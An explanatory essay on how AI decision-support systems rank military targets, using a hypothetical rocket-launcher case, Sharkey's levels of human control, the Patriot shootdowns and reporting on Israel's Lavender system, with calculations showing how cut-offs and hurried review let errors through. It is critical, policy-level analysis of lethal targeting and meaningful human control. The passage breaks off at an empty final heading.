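# Ranked target lists and the tendency to accept the top-ranked option under time pressure

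## What a ranked target list is and how people use one

A ranked target list is a list of candidate targets that software has ordered, usually by score. Armed forces use these lists in decision-support systems, which analyse data and offer options or recommendations to a person who makes the formal decision. The best-known examples are Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza, and the Maven Smart System, which US forces used against Iran in 2026. In 2018 the roboticist Noel Sharkey warned that a person who picks from a machine's list without time to think may not really control the attack. Whether he was right depends partly on military procedure and partly on psychology.

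In a hypothetical case, a brigade is under rocket fire and its headquarters is looking for the truck-mounted launchers. Software searches drone video and radar tracks and finds five trucks that could be launchers. It gives each a score between 0 and 1 and lists them on a screen, highest first. The duty officer has one strike available and about four minutes before a launcher would normally drive off.

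| Place | Candidate | Score | What the file holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Truck in an orchard | 0.91 | Right outline, hot engine; yesterday's photograph shows a crane on the bed |
| 2 | Truck behind a depot | 0.88 | Right outline; radar traced a rocket to the same block |
| 3 | Truck in a quarry | 0.71 | Half an outline, no second source |
| 4 | Truck in a barn | 0.64 | Heat through the roof, nothing visible |
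| 5 | Truck on a verge | 0.52 | Poor image; a clinic stands 80 metres away |

The orchard truck is a crane and the depot truck is a launcher. The screen shows only the first three columns. The officer has to open each file to see the fourth, which takes about a minute per file.

### From data to strike

A target goes through detection, nomination, checking, ranking and approval before it is attacked. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the latest public edition of US joint targeting doctrine, spreads this process over a six-phase cycle that starts with the commander's objectives and ends with a damage assessment. Most of the list-making happens in the second phase. Analysts who detect a possible target nominate it for development and open a file on it. Once the file meets a set standard, the target moves to a list of candidates.

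Checking a target involves vetting and validation. Vetting means checking whether the intelligence is right and whether the target does what the analysts think it does. Validation means checking whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018), a study of NATO practice that draws on conversations with more than fifty practitioners, treats vetting as something every target needs before nomination for attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make it optional because, they say, vetting every target would exhaust the intelligence agencies and leave too little capacity for high-risk cases. So even under the official rules, not every target on a US list has had an outside check of its identity.

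Validated targets go on a master list. For each period, the air, land, sea and special operations commands nominate the targets on it that they want attacked, and staff merge the nominations into one draft in priority order. In the NATO version that Ekelhof describes, a board with legal and political advisers then reviews the targets with the commander, who approves, disapproves or suspends each one. Thin intelligence is one reason not to approve a target. Units plan and carry out the attack only after this review.

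The duty officer with four minutes has no such board. Doctrine calls this dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during current operations, usually within the current 24 hours. In the U.S. Army's targeting manual, *FM 3-60* (2023), the decision on such a target depends on how critical it is compared with the others in the queue, what it is doing, and its dwell time. Dwell time is how long a target of that kind normally stays in one place, and it causes much of the time pressure.

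Software is now used in nearly every step of targeting. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that militaries use AI decision support across several phases of targeting, whereas they use autonomous weapons only to execute a mission. Some of this software is old and has a modest role, such as the programs Ekelhof mentions that estimate collateral damage or match weapons to targets. Newer systems are more directly involved in choosing targets. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examined reports on Israeli operations since October 2023 and concluded that such systems are increasingly used to identify, select and nominate targets. Commanders who use Maven can generate target lists by criteria such as "radar station", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. In a press account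 relayed by the Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026), a US defence official described a possible next step in which staff would give a generative AI system a list of targets, ask it to rank them, and vet its advice on which to strike first.

The formal decision stays with a person. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, in a report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The same report describes an unpublished revision of the joint doctrine, approved in April 2026, which envisages a move from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor.

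### Score, cut-off, ordering, recommendation

In the rocket case, the same AI software could present its results in four ways, and each would leave the officer with different work to do.

The system could show a bare score beside each truck, in no particular order. The officer must then decide how high a score is enough, which requires knowing what the score measures. If the scores are well calibrated, about 91 of every 100 trucks scored 0.91 are launchers. But a score may only measure how closely a truck resembles past examples, or it may combine the likelihood that the truck is a launcher with the value of destroying it.

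A cut-off is the score above which the software proposes a target. A cut-off of 0.70 passes the orchard, the depot and the quarry, and the officer only has to approve or reject each one. Even if the scores are well calibrated, the expected number of trucks mistaken for launchers among those three is 0.09 + 0.12 + 0.29, or 0.50. The chance that all three are launchers is 0.91 × 0.88 × 0.71, about 57 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. Lowering the cut-off to 0.60 adds the barn and raises the expected number of mistakes to 0.86. Whoever sets the cut-off therefore decides, before the officer starts work, how many errors to tolerate. Reports on Lavender describe a system of this type that proposes people as targets instead of vehicles.

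To evaluate a full ordering, people have to compare the targets and consider why one ranks above another. The ordering also hides the size of the gaps between them. The gap between the orchard and the depot is 0.03 and the gap between the depot and the quarry is 0.17, but on the screen each pair is one place apart. If the display leaves out the numbers, people can't tell a near tie from a clear lead.

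If the system gives a single recommendation ("strike the truck in the orchard"), the officer doesn't see the other four targets. The officer can accept or refuse, but refusing means searching for an alternative under time pressure. A list also shows the depot, which might prompt the officer to compare targets. But the ranking might give the top entry an authority that a lone suggestion would lack. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger, so results from an experiment on single recommendations may not hold for lists.

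Real systems mix these forms. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, mentions both target recommendations and ranked courses of action among the products commanders receive.

### Lists before software

Armies have long ranked targets, originally by hand, because there are usually more targets than weapons. AIAI's *Joint Integrated Prioritized Target List*, a glossary entry from an artificial intelligence institute in Edinburgh, defines the American version, citing a technical report from January 1994. The entry adds that the list is often just a collection of the lists that the component commands sent in.

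In the U.S. Army, a working group recommends target priorities "according to its judgment", with advice from the targeting officer and the field artillery intelligence officer. The group considers when each target will appear, whether sensors can find and track it, and whether the unit can hit it with the effect the commander wants. If the proposal conflicts with the commander's guidance, staff must note this on the list. The commander then approves or amends the proposal. Under the Army's manual, staff should avoid setting too many priorities, because they dilute the effort.

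Lists made by hand also have thresholds. The same manual's target selection standards separate targets from suspected targets, which somebody must confirm before an attack. In the manual's example, an enemy artillery battery qualifies for cannon fire if its location is known to within 150 metres, and for attack aircraft if it is known to within a kilometre. These limits work much like a cut-off on a score, but they are distances rather than unitless numbers such as 0.91, so an officer can see what they measure and challenge them.

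The joint list also has a "cut line", a term that can be confusing. The U.S. Army's *FM 6-20-10*, an older targeting manual, uses it for the point below which targets will not be struck. The Joint Chiefs of Staff explain that the line is only an estimate of the resources available, so a target below it may still be attacked and one above it may not. The line does not indicate how sure anyone is that an entry is a real target.

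Doctrine calls for validating targets before ranking them, so the top target is the one that is currently most important among those that have already passed a check. In the rocket case, the software instead ranks targets by how likely they are to be launchers. An officer trained on the older kind of list could easily think the orchard ranks first because it is the most important target, and assume that someone has already confirmed what it is.

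When software sets the order, the number of targets struck changes too. US forces hit more than 2,000 targets in about the first week of the 2026 campaign against Iran, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The first day's average was one target every 86 seconds. We can't infer from this how long anyone spent on a given target, because many people work in parallel and planners may have prepared targets well beforehand. But a staff that has to approve targets at that pace needs either many more reviewers or much shorter reviews.

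These systems are meant to save time. Ekelhof found that a thorough analysis of one enemy target system, such as an oil network, can take many months. Bloomberg reports that the US military expects, in its revised doctrine, that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it. People could use the time saved on collecting and sorting information to examine the evidence for and against an option, or to carry out more strikes. Ekelhof thought the technology might increase human control by giving people a better picture of the battlefield, or might lead to an unacceptable loss of control.

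Working groups and software also differ in how easily an officer can find out the reasons for a ranking. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) distinguishes older rule-based tools, which always give the same output for the same input, from systems that learn patterns from large volumes of data. Anyone can check a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, but it is often hard to trace how a learned model got from its input to its output. An officer can ask a colleague why a working group put the orchard first, whereas software shows an explanation only if its designers built one in, and reading it takes up some of the four minutes.

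### Why an officer might take the top entry, or refuse it

Suppose the officer orders a strike on the orchard without opening a file. Several different habits of mind could produce that choice.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, including by not looking for contrary evidence. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, divide the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong guidance, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. The officer's strike on the crane is an error of this kind. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a driver misses a low-bridge warning because the satnav didn't flag it. An example for the officer would be a sixth truck, plainly visible on the video, that nobody looks at because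 the software never listed it.

Anchoring occurs when the first value a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it, even if they then adjust. A buyer who sees a used car advertised at £9,000 is pleased to haggle it down to £8,000, though she would have valued it at £6,500 without the advertisement. An officer who reads 0.91 and then finds the photograph of the crane may only downgrade the orchard to "probably still a launcher". The same officer might have dismissed the truck at once if the photograph had come first.

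A position effect is the extra chance an option has of being chosen because of its place in a list, apart from its merit. For example, a diner who can't decide between curries might order the first one on the menu, but would have ordered a different one if it had been listed first. A target list could have this effect even if it were written by hand.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when following it would have been better. For example, someone caught in the rain once may stop trusting a weather app that still forecasts better than he does. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode that identification under extreme stress.

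Kahn and colleagues point out that strong automation bias rules out strong aversion, but a person without the bias need not be averse and may trust the machine about as much as it deserves. That makes the officer's choice harder to interpret. The officer has no time to open a file, so choosing the orchard, the best bet on the screen, is sensible even though it turns out to be wrong. A high rate of agreement with the software is therefore weak evidence of automation bias by itself.

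An ordinary ranked list also makes the explanations hard to distinguish, because the top entry is at once the machine's highest-scored option, the first number the officer reads and the first item on the page. Experimenters have to test each explanation separately. To find a position effect, they shuffle the order and leave the scores and files unchanged. To test for anchoring, they change the number people see first, keep the evidence fixed, and measure how far the final estimate moves. To test for automation bias, they run trials in which the machine is wrong and the evidence against it is available, with a comparison group that works from the same files unaided. To test for aversion, they run trials in which the machine is right and measure how often people overrule it and do worse as a result, and perhaps whether they do so more often than they would overrule a human adviser who gave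 the same advice.

These definitions don't include time pressure, so a claim about its effect requires comparing people who have four minutes to decide with people who have forty. A selection is nominal if it would have been the same whether or not the machine's proposal was right. To test for this, an experimenter could show half the officers a list with a real launcher in first place and the other half a list with a crane in first place, with the same score. If both groups order the strike equally often, their approval is not filtering out the machine's mistakes.

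## Noel Sharkey's 2018 warning and the argument behind it

Sharkey's warning comes from a short paper he wrote for the 2018 UN talks on autonomous weapons, as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against such weapons. Governments had been discussing "meaningful human control" at these talks since 2014 without settling what it required. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* proposed an answer based on the psychology of reasoning, with a scale of five levels of control. In the paper's only sentence on ranked lists, Sharkey calls a rank-ordered list "particularly problematic" because automation bias could create a tendency to accept the top target unless the person has enough time and "attentional space" to deliberate.

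Careful reasoning requires both time and attentional space, which is freedom from distractions and competing tasks. An officer who has forty minutes but is also answering two radios has enough time but lacks attentional space.

### Five levels of control

Sharkey had presented the same five levels at a Red Cross meeting of experts in March 2014. His summary in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014) is more lenient than the 2018 paper.

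| Level | Who does what | Verdict in 2014 | Verdict in 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Acceptable in a suitable decision-making environment | The ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable in a suitable decision-making environment | Could be acceptable if the person is shown to deliberate |
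| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Could be acceptable with enough time | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable risk | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks it without a person | Unacceptable risk | Unacceptable |

A ranked list belongs to Level 2. But an officer who looks only at the first entry and approves it is doing the same work as at Level 3, approving a single recommendation, which Sharkey had come to reject by 2018. He supports that rejection with an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings on a missile-control interface. He blames automation bias for the problems at both levels, but he doesn't explain why more time could make a ranked list acceptable and couldn't do the same for a single recommendation. One possible reason is that a list at least keeps the alternatives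 in view.

The 2018 paper ends with conditions that any commander should meet, including full awareness of the target area at the time of the attack, enough time to deliberate, and a way to call the attack off quickly. Sharkey sets the same conditions for Level 1, so a person choosing from a list meets them only if they know nearly as much as someone who found the target unaided. The duty officer in the rocket case sees only a location and a score, and so would not meet them.

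Some on Sharkey's side of the debate would let the acceptable level of control depend on the weapon and its use. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini's report for the same committee, makes Levels 1 and 2 the default but allows internationally agreed exceptions, though not for Level 5. Approval of a single proposal might be enough for targets that people had chosen at the planning stage. A veto might be enough for systems such as Israel's Iron Dome that defend occupied sites or vehicles.

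The idea of grading control in steps is much older. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely steer underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms with varying amounts of computer help. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the two engineers proposed their levels to counter the notion, common at the time, that a system is either automated or not, and never intended them as guidance for designers. Sharkey uses his own levels more ambitiously, to decide which weapons are acceptable.

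Sheridan and Verplank's scale has ten steps, from the person doing the whole job to the computer doing it and deciding whether to tell anyone. At the second step the computer offers a set of options, and at the third it also suggests one, which the person need not follow. Sharkey's Level 2 covers both steps. His sentence about ranked lists is in effect a warning that an ordered list belongs at the third step, even when its designers think it belongs at the second.

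A one-dimensional scale also suggests that a person loses control whenever the machine does more. Shneiderman (2020) separates the degree of automation from the degree of human control and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. In the rocket case, software that searched all the video could leave the officer four minutes to read files instead of none, which would increase both automation and control. In *Staying in the loop*, Sharkey (2016) similarly sought to balance the best of human abilities with the best of computer functions.

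### The argument, step by step

Sharkey doesn't set his argument out formally, but it can be rebuilt from his primer and his remarks on Level 2:

1. Judging a target takes deliberation. Someone has to consider whether the target is legitimate, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and whom else the attack might harm.
2. Deliberation needs attention and memory, so stress, distraction or pressure for a quick answer can disrupt it.
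3. Fast, automatic reasoning starts first, and its answer stands unless the person deliberately overrides it.
4. Automatic reasoning tends to accept suggestions, suppress doubt and ignore evidence that is missing.
5. A ranked list contains a ready suggestion, namely the first entry.

It follows that a hurried or distracted person will tend to accept the first entry, whether or not it is right.

In the rocket case, a truck hidden in an orchard and a score of 0.91 make a coherent story about a launcher, and nothing on the screen contradicts it. Sharkey's own example is a man firing a rifle, who looks hostile until someone looks around and sees the wolf that is after his goats.

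Sharkey's steps have different kinds of support. He relies mainly on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* for the second, third and fourth. He also cites a 1996 review of automation bias by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, and a 1979 experiment on how people's prior beliefs affect their reading of new evidence. Cummings's experiment is the only one he cites that used a weapons interface, and he uses it to argue against Level 3, where the software proposes one solution. He cites nothing for the fifth step, about ranking, but infers it from the others and says, with suitable caution, that automation bias "could" create the tendency.

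The inference is plausible, but it makes a prediction that evidence on single recommendations can't confirm. If the order of the list is part of the problem, haste should do more damage when the list is ranked than when it isn't. An experimenter would need four groups of officers, all with the same five trucks and the same files. Suppose the officers order a strike on the crane in the following proportions (the numbers are invented):

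| | Forty minutes | Four minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trucks in no particular order | 20% | 35% |
| Trucks ranked, crane first | 25% | 70% |

Haste adds 15 percentage points without the ranking and 45 with it, so the ranking increases the effect of haste by 30 points. If haste added 15 points with or without the ranking, Sharkey would be right about time pressure but wrong to single out ranked lists.

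### How much depends on two kinds of reasoning

Sharkey presents the division between automatic and deliberative reasoning as well established, with over a hundred years of research behind it. He says his two types are exactly the same as Kahneman's System 1 and System 2. Psychologists disagree more than this suggests, and Kahneman himself described the two systems as useful fictions.

In 2018 the psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh objected that researchers had not shown that the features of each type reliably go together. They argued that a mental process can be fast without being unintentional, unconscious or hard to control. A skilled driver, for instance, brakes quickly but on purpose. If Melnikoff and Bargh are right, we can't infer from the speed of an officer's decision that it was uncritical.

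Experiments have given mixed support to the claim that people accept suggestions by default. In 1990 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people statements about the meaning of unfamiliar words, told them a moment later whether each was true or false, and sometimes interrupted them with a second task. The interruptions made people more likely to misremember false statements as true, which fits Sharkey's fourth step well. But in 2005 Uri Hasson and colleagues found that interruption did not have this effect when learning that a statement was false gave people useful information. Learning that a truck is not a launcher is useful to an officer, so it isn't clear that Gilbert's result applies there.

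Kahneman and Gary Klein, who studied the intuitions of fire commanders, agreed in 2009 that experts' quick judgements can be trusted when the environment has regular patterns and the expert has had enough practice with feedback to learn them. Officers who review targets probably get too little feedback. A fire commander sees within minutes whether a floor held, but an officer at a headquarters who approves a strike on a truck may never find out what was in it.

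Sharkey's conclusion about ranked lists depends only on people checking less when they have less time or more to attend to, and then relying on whatever answer is in front of them. Experimenters can measure this directly, and it can be true even if the mind doesn't have two systems. The criticism of the two-system theory does weaken his stronger language, such as his claim that automatic reasoning "will be certain" an ambiguous target is legitimate. Some hurried officers will feel doubt and approve anyway, because they think the top entry is still the best choice. Training them to be sceptical would do little, but a quicker way to open the file might help a lot.

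### The Patriot shootdowns

Sharkey uses the US Army's Patriot air defence system as his example of what happens when people have only a short time to veto an attack. Patriot shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the invasion of Iraq. He dates the shootdowns to 2004, but both happened in 2003.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March (early on 23 March local time). According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at it. The system sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. It fired, killing the pilot and navigator. Bode and Watts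 (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, date the second shootdown to 2 April and put the total deaths at three. Two of the system's eleven engagements in the campaign (18 per cent) were against these aircraft.

Much of this supports Sharkey. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that they had little training in spotting false alarms. Bode and Watts report that a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training made the decision on the Tornado. They add that the Army had cut its crews' training and experience because it was so confident in the automatic mode.

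This was less clearly a failed veto. In automatic mode the Patriot can fire unless somebody stops it, which is Sharkey's Level 4. Bode and Watts write that US forces used that mode in the 2003 invasion. But the Ministry of Defence states that the crew launched the missile after the track had met all the criteria, which sounds more like approval at Level 3. Either way, the crew was judging one alleged missile and had no ranked list.

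Haste was only one of the causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world rather than just those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Even with ten minutes to think, the battery's crew would have lacked most of this information.

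More time would probably have saved the Tornado, but not for the reason Sharkey gives. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held its fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew might therefore not have needed to reason any better.

### Options that never reach the list

Sharkey worries about how people choose among the targets on a list. How a target gets onto the list is a separate problem. In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that software can settle a decision by determining which options a commander sees. Talbert distinguishes this triage trap, in which the alternatives have already been removed, from automation bias, in which the commander can still see them.

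Suppose the rocket software shows only trucks that score above 0.90. The officer sees the orchard but not the depot, where the real launcher is. With an hour to spare and no distractions, the officer might open the orchard file, find the crane and refuse the strike. Sharkey's remedy protects the officer's reasoning, but even a careful reading of that file wouldn't reveal the depot, which the software left out.

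The officer may also overlook the option of not striking. The screen has five rows, each with a truck, and no row for "none of these". An officer who asks "which one?" has already skipped the question of whether any of them justifies an attack. Talbert thinks AI recommendations can lead to strikes that a commander would otherwise not have ordered. This could also happen with an unranked list, even if every entry is a genuine military target.

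Human staffs also leave things out, and a commander who saw every truck in the district would be no better off, but an officer can ask an analyst what didn't make the list. Talbert offers no experiment to show how often software hides something important, but he does describe a training exercise in which an AI system monitoring hotel cameras lost a man who slipped out of a side exit with his head lowered and a simple disguise. The system had lowered the priority of that camera's feed. An analyst found him by rewinding the footage by hand and recognising his walk, but might have had no reason to look if another sensor hadn't suggested that he had left the building.

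Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when software must show rival explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty. He also proposes several checks at the point of decision:

- Someone other than the person who found the target should authorise the attack, where staffing allows.
- The person deciding should state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria now.
- Questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it.
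- The software should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement.

He concedes that these checks take time and staff, and that people under pressure may treat them as a formality. The last check is also harder to apply to a ranked list, because an officer who sees the orchard at the top knows which truck the software favours even with the 0.91 hidden. To get an independent judgement, the designers would have to hide the order too.

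### A test for nominal selection

An army can check whether its reviewers are really choosing by measuring the wrong-acceptance rate, which is how often they accept the top entry when it is wrong. Their overall rate of accepting the top entry is not a useful measure of this.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 lists have a wrong top entry. A careful reviewer rejects 60 of the wrong entries and a hurried reviewer rejects 10. Both accept all 900 correct ones. A third reviewer rejects one entry in ten at random without reading anything.

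| | Careful | Hurried | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct entries accepted, out of 900 | 900 | 900 | 810 |
| Wrong entries accepted, out of 100 | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| Overall acceptance | 94% | 99% | 90% |
| Wrong-acceptance rate | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Share of accepted entries that are wrong | 4.3% | 9.1% | 10% |

The careful and hurried reviewers' acceptance rates differ by only five percentage points, but the hurried one lets through more than twice as many errors. The random reviewer looks the strictest of the three, yet ten per cent of the entries it accepts are wrong, the same share as before review.

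We have to compare how often each reviewer accepts correct entries with how often they accept wrong ones to identify the random reviewer. The difference is 60 percentage points for the careful reviewer (100 minus 40), 10 for the hurried one and zero for the random one. The random reviewer's selection is entirely nominal because their answer doesn't depend on whether the machine was right, and the hurried reviewer's is close to nominal.

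Overall acceptance becomes even less informative as the software improves. If reviewers accept every correct entry, then:

overall acceptance = 1 − (share of top entries that are wrong × share of those that the reviewer rejects)

If 10 per cent of lists contained errors, the acceptance rate would be 94 per cent for the careful reviewer and 99 per cent for the hurried one. If 1 per cent did, the rates would be 99.4 and 99.9 per cent. The reviewers would differ as much as before, but hardly anyone would notice from their acceptance rates.

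It is hard to find out which entries were wrong. Forces may never learn what a rejected target was, and an inspection after a strike may not settle who or what was there. An exercise can avoid this problem by planting known errors among real entries, much as airport security managers insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test screeners. An exercise needs many planted errors to estimate a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches six out of ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 26 to 88 per cent.

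The test also needs to include several kinds of errors. A reviewer can spot a crane from one fact, but Sharkey also expects the reviewer to judge necessity and likely harm to civilians. A truck can be a real launcher and still be the wrong thing to attack. The test also can't detect a triage trap, because a reviewer who rejects every wrong entry may still never see the right one.

### Estimating review time

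When nobody has run such a test, outsiders often fall back on how much time reviewers had. The average is easy to work out:

mean review time per target = (number of reviewers × working time of each) ÷ number of targets

Ten reviewers who each work eight hours have 4,800 minutes in total, or 4.8 minutes per target if they handle 1,000 targets. If two people have to check every target, each has 2.4 minutes per target.

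The formula gives an upper limit, because reviewers also take breaks, wait for files to load and answer the phone. It also doesn't show how the time was spread. The same ten people could have spent one minute on each of 900 targets and 39 minutes on each of the other 100, and the average would still be 4.8 minutes. Spending longer on the difficult cases may be sensible, but the 900 quick approvals might still include most of the mistakes.

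The biggest practical problem is that armies rarely publish how many reviewers they have. At the pace of the first day of the Iran campaign, one reviewer on duty at a time would have had 86 seconds per target, and fifty on duty at a time would have had about 72 minutes.

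## Lavender in Gaza: scores, a cut-off and reported twenty-second checks

Lavender is software that the Israeli army has used in Gaza to help find suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published the first detailed account of it, *‘Lavender’* by the journalist Yuval Abraham, in April 2024. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked first-hand with AI-generated targets. One, a senior officer he calls B., said he spent 20 seconds on each name before approving it. The Israeli military says its analysts must examine every target independently, and later reporting supports parts of both accounts.

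### From a rating to a strike

According to the officers, Lavender analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rates almost all of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred from a 2023 presentation by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, that the method is probably "positive unlabelled learning". Developers give an algorithm one group of people they believe to be militants and a much larger group whose status is unknown. The algorithm finds features that are common in the first group and uses them to score everyone else. Human Rights Watch believes the tool in the presentation was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

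A rating of this kind measures how closely someone resembles known militants. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200 listed features that could raise it, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Innocent people can have these features too. Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because their communication patterns resembled those of militants.

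The army then chose a cut-off, and anyone above it became a potential target. B. said the number of people above the line reached 37,000 at its peak, which is about 1.6 per cent of the population, and changed constantly as the line moved. For suspected junior militants, the officers described roughly these steps:

1. Lavender gave a person a rating above the cut-off.
2. An officer checked that the person was male, for instance by listening to a recording of his voice.
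3. An officer entered the name in tracking software, which sent an alert when the man seemed to be at home.
4. Officers compared the number of civilians they expected to kill with a fixed limit.
5. The air force bombed the house, sometimes hours after the alert.

Lavender was at first only an aid to analysts. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of its names and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the raw intelligence or asking why it had picked someone.

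The data scientists did rank people. The Unit 8200 officer said in his presentation, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." But the reviewing officer accepted or rejected one name at a time instead of choosing from a ranked list. That puts Lavender at Level 3 on Sharkey's scale, while ranked lists are at Level 2. By B.'s account, the ratings didn't set the order of attack either, because a marked man became a target as soon as he came home. Lavender is therefore evidence about how people check a machine's proposals, but not about whether ranking those proposals makes the checking worse.

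### What a check for men can catch

The army assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake, because Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings. The check removed only women, so men listed by mistake stayed on the list. Suppose 1,000 names include 100 mistakes, 20 of them women. The check removes those 20 and leaves 80 mistakes among 980 names, so the share of mistakes falls from 10 per cent to about 8.

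For the men, selection is nominal by design, because even a deeply sceptical officer who followed the procedure would have passed all 80 remaining mistakes.

Some mistakes also arise after the rating. B. said most of Lavender's errors occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, distinguishes classifying someone as a militant from establishing that he is the person at a given location. When a phone changes hands, the person at the location can be misidentified even if the militant was classified correctly. The army's sample reportedly tested affiliation with Hamas, so the 90 per cent figure probably excludes many of these errors. It also excludes cases in which the man had left the house before the bomb fell, which several of Abraham's sources described.

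The figure is imprecise even as a measure of affiliation. If the sample had 300 people and analysts judged 270 of them correctly identified, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 86 to 93 per cent. On a list of 37,000, that means roughly 2,600 to 5,100 wrong names. This assumes that the analysts judged the sample correctly and that the full list was as accurate as the sample. The second assumption fails if the army later lowered the cut-off.

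### Lowering the cut-off

B. said it did. On days without enough targets, he told Abraham, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The real distribution of ratings isn't public, but an invented one shows what such a change can do:

| Cut-off | People listed | Wrongly listed | Share wrong | Share wrong among those just added | Time for 20-second checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | – | 56 hours |
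| 80 | 20,000 | 4,000 | 20% | 30% | 111 hours |
| 70 | 40,000 | 16,000 | 40% | 60% | 222 hours |

Lowering the cut-off score from 90 to 70 makes the list four times as long, with sixteen times as many mistakes. Most of the people in the last group added are not militants. But a man rated 72 gets the same check as a man rated 98, and both pass. The full list takes longer to check, though no single case looks harder, so nothing prompts the officer to slow down.

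An officer can also keep trusting the system after the conditions that justified that trust have changed. B. said his colleagues had checked more carefully at first and stopped once they saw that Lavender was right most of the time. In the invented example, that trust would be reasonable at a cut-off of 90 but badly misplaced at 70.

Wolf points out that stricter standards of accuracy, such as a higher cut-off, let more real militants go undetected, and that the same staff can review fewer names if they spend more time on each. The choice of cut-off affects far more people than any single approval does.

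The army could also lengthen the list by changing who counted as a militant. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Including them could raise the ratings of similar people, so a civil defence worker might score 95 and be listed even under a strict cut-off. B. recalled periods when the definition of "Hamas operative" was broadened to include police officers and civil defence staff. He thought it was a shame to waste bombs on them.

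### What twenty seconds per name adds up to

Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. Ten officers splitting the list would each finish in less than 21 hours.

B. was describing his own routine for suspected junior militants during one part of the war, so his account doesn't establish that the army reviewed 37,000 people this way. The 37,000 were potential targets, and nobody has shown that officers approved all of them. B. also said that the expected civilian harm was examined separately after his check.

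Abraham's sources don't agree on the dates either. An officer called E. said the army mass-bombed junior militants only in the first week or two, then stopped, mainly to save bombs. Others said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and tens of thousands of names went into the tracking software a few weeks later.

B. said he did dozens of these checks a day. At 20 seconds each, even 90 checks would take only half an hour. He may have had plenty of other work, but it is doubtful that lack of time fully explains why the checks were so short. B. himself explained that officers only needed to establish that the target was a man.

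In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Elliott (2024) calculates from the Israeli Air Force's published strike figures that the force attacked 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of the war, or 36 an hour. He guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any one time. Each target would then have had at most 17 minutes of one lawyer's time, and Elliott doubts that careful review was possible.

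But those strikes came before the reported approval of Lavender's lists, and Elliott accepts that the army had probably validated some of the targets earlier. In a reply to his article, Cox, a former military lawyer, objected that a lawyer doesn't have to review every target file, and that doing so is a best practice only when staffing allows.

### The military's denial and later reporting

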